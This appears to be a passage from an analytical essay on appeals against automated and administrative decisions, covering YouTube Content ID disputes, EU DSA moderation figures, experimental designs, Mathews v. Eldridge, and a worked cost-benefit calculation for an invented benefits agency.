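Content ID makes most of its first decisions with no human involvement. It compares uploaded videos with files from copyright owners and makes a claim when they match. The owner can then block the video or, far more often, take its advertising revenue.

Uploaders who dispute a copyright claim on YouTube usually win, but YouTube doesn't judge who is right. According to its transparency report for the second half of 2023, the dispute goes to the claimant, who can release the claim or reinstate it. If the claimant doesn't reply within 30 days, the claim lapses and YouTube counts the dispute as a success for the uploader. Some successful disputes may therefore involve valid claims that the claimant didn't think were worth defending.

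In that half-year, uploaders appealed only 6 percent of the disputes they lost, although more than half of all appeals succeeded. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that uploaders disputed 1.13 percent of claims made by hand, about twice the rate for automated claims (0.54 percent). This doesn't show that manual claims were wrong more often, since copyright owners may use them for videos that are harder to judge.

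A failed appeal doesn't prove that the original decision was right either. In October 2026, the company Media Nov Records used an automated tool to claim ownership of musician Samantha Shokin's recording of a public-domain 19th-century Bulgarian folk song. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) reports that YouTube's system removed her video and rejected both of her appeals. Media Nov Records dropped the claim within minutes of a journalist emailing it. Any statistic that treats upheld decisions as correct would have counted the removal as correct after each appeal.

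#### Content moderation under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act is meant to produce better figures on content moderation, where software often removes a post before anyone has seen it. Online platforms above a certain size must let users complain for free, and may not decide the complaints by software alone. They must also publish the number of complaints and reversals, and indicators of how often their automated tools make mistakes. Google's *EU DSA Report* for the first half of 2025, for example, covers services including Search, Maps and YouTube.

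The error indicators could be more valuable than the complaint figures because a platform can calculate them from a random sample of everything it removed. Complaint figures cover only users who complained, and a platform can't tell from the number of reversals how many posts moderators restored because of a user's explanation and how many they would have restored anyway after a second look.

### Experiments that could isolate the effect

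To find out whether participation improves decisions, an agency has to compare decisions made with and without it. The agency also needs a standard of correctness that does not depend on the appeal. It could pay independent examiners to obtain payroll records, interview claimants where necessary and work out the right answer. The agency would not tell the examiners what the software or the reviewer had decided.

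The simplest design is a blind second review of refusals that nobody contested. The agency mixes a random sample of them with contested cases, removes the original result and gives them all to the examiners. This shows how many people who didn't contest a refusal were wrongly denied. The inspector general's study came close, although its experts knew that every case was a denial. *PIP administrative exercise for MM* (2026) is the final report on a large exercise that British officials carried out after a 2019 Supreme Court ruling changed how they assess PIP claims. Such an exercise can reach people who never appealed, but it looks only for the effects of one legal error, so it can't estimate the overall error rate.

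A second review can correct mistakes even if the claimant submits nothing. To separate the effect of the review from that of the claimant's input, the agency can have two reviewers decide each of the 232 contested cases independently. One sees the claimant's statement and evidence, and the other sees only what the software had. Suppose the reviewers without the statements correct 15 wrong denials and create 10 wrong grants, while those with the statements correct 40 and create 24. The second review then accounts for a net gain of 5 correct decisions, and the claimants' input for another 11. This matters because the agency could review all 2,000 refusals without waiting for claimants to write. The experiment in which students predicted grades with and without an interview was similar, though the students were making forecasts rather than checking facts.

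Neither design shows what would happen if more people contested. For this, the agency can phone a random half of the people it refuses and offer to help them reply. Say that 22 percent of this group contest, compared with 12 percent of the others. Since chance determined who got a call, any systematic difference in the accuracy of the final decisions should come from the extra contests, provided that the call affects decisions in no other way. (Reviewers should therefore not know who got one.) The effect of each extra contest is

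effect = (accuracy with calls − accuracy without) / (contest rate with calls − contest rate without)

If the examiners find that 82.3 percent of final decisions are correct in the group that got calls and 80.8 percent in the other, the effect is the 1.5-point difference divided by the 10-point difference in contest rates, or 0.15. Every 100 additional contests would therefore lead to 15 more correct decisions. This result applies to people who contest because someone phoned them, and their cases may be stronger or weaker than those of people who would have contested anyway.

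An agency this small would struggle to run the experiment alone. With 1,000 people in each group, a standard test would reliably detect only differences of about five percentage points or more. To detect a difference of 1.5 points, the agency would need roughly 11,000 people in each group, so it would have to run the trial for years or join with other agencies.

Trials like this seem to be rare. In the FTC's credit-report study, a broadly representative group of consumers got help checking their files, but there was no comparison group without help. Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, studied a Harvard legal clinic that randomly offered free representation to people involved in appeals over unemployment benefits. The offer had no detectable effect on whether they won, and it slowed their cases down. But some people who got no offer found a representative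 elsewhere, and everyone in the study already had an appeal under way. The result is therefore about the value of one clinic's help and doesn't show how valuable it is to be heard.

### *Mathews v. Eldridge* and Mashaw's criticism

American courts have a well-known test for deciding whether an extra procedure is worth its cost. It comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court let officials stop George Eldridge's disability benefits on the basis of a questionnaire and his doctors' reports, without an oral hearing first. Courts weigh three factors:

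1. the private interest that the decision affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and how much an additional safeguard would probably reduce the risk;
3. the government's interest, including the money and staff time that the safeguard would take.

The test resembles Posner's comparison of error costs and direct costs.

Both sides in the case cited reversal rates. The rate was 58.6 percent for decisions appealed after an unsuccessful reconsideration and 3.3 percent overall. The Court said that bare statistics are rarely a satisfactory measure of fairness. It considered these especially doubtful because people could submit new evidence at any stage, and new medical examinations were held in roughly 30 to 40 percent of appealed cases.

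Mashaw criticized the decision the same year in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication in Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). He mainly objected that the three factors lack a theory of value. The Court asked how much a hearing would improve accuracy, but hardly considered the harm to a person's dignity when officials declare him fit for work without letting him speak. The test also favours whatever is easy to count, such as the price of a hearing, over harms that are hard to quantify, such as humiliation. Mashaw doubted that courts could apply the test even on its own utilitarian terms, since they would need to know the social costs and benefits of paying people while their cases are undecided.

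In *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974), Mashaw argued that hearings for the few people who appeal are a poor way to keep a mass benefits programme accurate, and that agencies should manage the quality of all their decisions. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, makes a related proposal that courts defer to agencies that have audited their AI systems against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. Caputo expects this to lighten the procedural burden, because an agency can often reuse one evaluation across many decisions.

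Like Huq's case for repairing the system, this argument is strongest where one fault affects many people. But auditors who work only from the agency's records would approve the entry that said the amputee had "no foot problems". Some auditors have to talk to claimants, and objections are a cheap way to choose which ones.

### Putting a price on the hearings

For the invented agency, we can do the calculation that Mashaw thought courts could not, because we know how many of its decisions are wrong. Suppose the agency is in Britain and pays a disability benefit that lasts for years, so errors cost more than in the earlier examples. A wrong denial does £10,000 of harm, a wrong grant does £4,000, and each review costs £150.

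The 40 corrected denials are worth £400,000. The 24 wrong grants cost £96,000, and the 232 reviews cost £34,800:

£400,000 − £96,000 − £34,800 = £269,200

At these prices, the procedure is well worth its cost. If a wrong denial also did only £4,000 of harm, the corrections would be worth £160,000 and the net benefit would fall to £29,200. The procedure would break even at £3,270 of harm per wrong denial.

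The table shows how the result also depends on the reviewers.

| Sound denials that reviewers wrongly reverse | Wrong denial does £10,000 of harm | Wrong denial does £4,000 of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | about £269,000 gain | about £29,000 gain |
| 25% | about £205,000 gain | about £35,000 loss |

With the worse reviewers, appeals create as many errors as they correct, but the procedure is still worth £205,000 if a wrong denial is much more harmful than a wrong grant. An agency that only counted errors would find no benefit. To decide whether to keep the procedure, someone therefore has to put a figure on the harm from each kind of error, and Dworkin would want the figure for wrong denials to include the injustice as well as the hardship.

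The loss in the bottom right corner is the cost of the reviews, £150 for each person heard, because the two kinds of error cancel out. Someone who thinks the agency owes people a hearing for its own sake can ask whether giving them one is worth £150.

Delay reduces the benefit of a correction. The tribunal that hears PIP appeals took an average of 37 weeks to close a benefits or child support case in April to June 2026, and its backlog had grown by 63 percent in a year. If a quarter of the harm from a wrong denial happens before the correction arrives, the 40 corrections are worth £300,000 instead of £400,000, and the net benefit drops to about £169,000. Even short delays can be costly when a patient stays in hospital while waiting. AHCA/NCAL's *New Government Reports Show High Denial and Overturn Rates* reports that nursing-facility appeals in Medicare Advantage typically took six days and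 that 17 percent took ten or more. AHCA/NCAL represents nursing facilities, so it has an interest in the matter.

The calculation leaves out the claimants' own time, which can easily exceed the agency's. If each of the 232 people spends two days collecting documents and each day is worth £80, contesting costs them £37,120 in total, more than the agency spends on all the reviews. With errors priced equally, including this cost turns the £29,200 gain into a loss of nearly £8,000. An agency that saves money by making people prove what it could look up itself has only shifted the expense to them.

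### People who never contest

Participation can produce a positive total benefit that is unevenly shared. Of the 400 people the agency wrongly denies, suppose half live near a free advice centre and half don't, and that 120 in each group have decisive information. If 60 of the first group contest and 12 of the second, the total is still 72. With equal chances of winning, people near the advice centre get about 33 of the 40 corrections, and the others get about 7. Wrong denials fall from 200 to 167 in the first group but only to 193 in the second, so the agency's decisions become more accurate overall but less equal between the groups.

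It is debatable whether this is unfair to the second group, because nobody in it is worse off than before. Abolishing appeals would restore equality by harming the people who now win. It is usually better to extend help to people who don't have it. In Northern Ireland, appellants had no representative in 60 of the 74 appeals about attendance allowance, a benefit for disabled pensioners, in the year to March 2026 (Law Centre NI, 2026).

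Comparing the success rates of people with and without a representative wouldn't show how much representation helps, since advisers may choose the strongest cases, or only the most desperate people may seek help. Offering help at random avoids this problem.

Participation sometimes makes people who stay silent worse off. If a college with 100 places admits someone on appeal, another applicant may lose a place, probably one who didn't know how to complain. The same happens when a benefits programme with a fixed budget wrongly grants claims and uses up money meant for others.

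An organization may also become careless about its first decisions because it expects people to report the mistakes. Suppose the agency saves money on data checks and its wrong denials rise from 400 to 500. If appeals still correct one in ten, the number left uncorrected rises from 360 to 450. Nearly all of the extra harm falls on people who don't contest, while those who do may hardly notice because they get their money in the end.

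Some organizations save money when people don't appeal wrong decisions. Suppose an insurer saves $1,000 each time it wrongly refuses treatment, and reverses every refusal that someone appeals. If people appeal 11.5 percent of refusals, the insurer keeps an average of $885 per wrongful refusal, less the cost of handling appeals. It could still truthfully claim to correct every mistake that patients report. The inspector general describes a potential incentive for Medicare Advantage insurers to deny care, because the government pays them a fixed amount per patient. That is a reason not to let them use appeals as their only check, though it doesn't establish that any of them denies care on purpose.

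The random sample from 2019 gives some idea of how many wrong denials appeals leave uncorrected. Insurers eventually reversed about 3 percent of the prior authorization denials, according to the Medicare Rights Center. Even if every reversal corrected a real mistake, about 10 percent of all denials were wrong and stayed in place, more than three for each one corrected.

An agency can look for this problem by recording who contests decisions and who wins, broken down by characteristics such as language, disability and access to advice. It should compare these figures with the original refusals. The inspector general found that insurers refused 40 percent of requests for skilled nursing care for people already living in nursing homes, compared with 11 percent of requests for everyone else. The difference may have a medical explanation. But if the residents also appealed less often, perhaps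 because they were ill or confused, appeal statistics would understate the problem.

The invented agency could also review a random 200 of the 1,768 refusals that nobody contested. At £150 each, this would cost £30,000, slightly less than hearing the 232 people who did contest. About 37 of the 200 would be wrong denials. If reviewers could recognize a third of them from the file, they would correct about 12, far fewer than the 40 from contested cases. The sample is an expensive way to correct individual errors, but it would show the agency which mistakes people don't report, and a fault found in several files could help the agency find many more files with the same fault.
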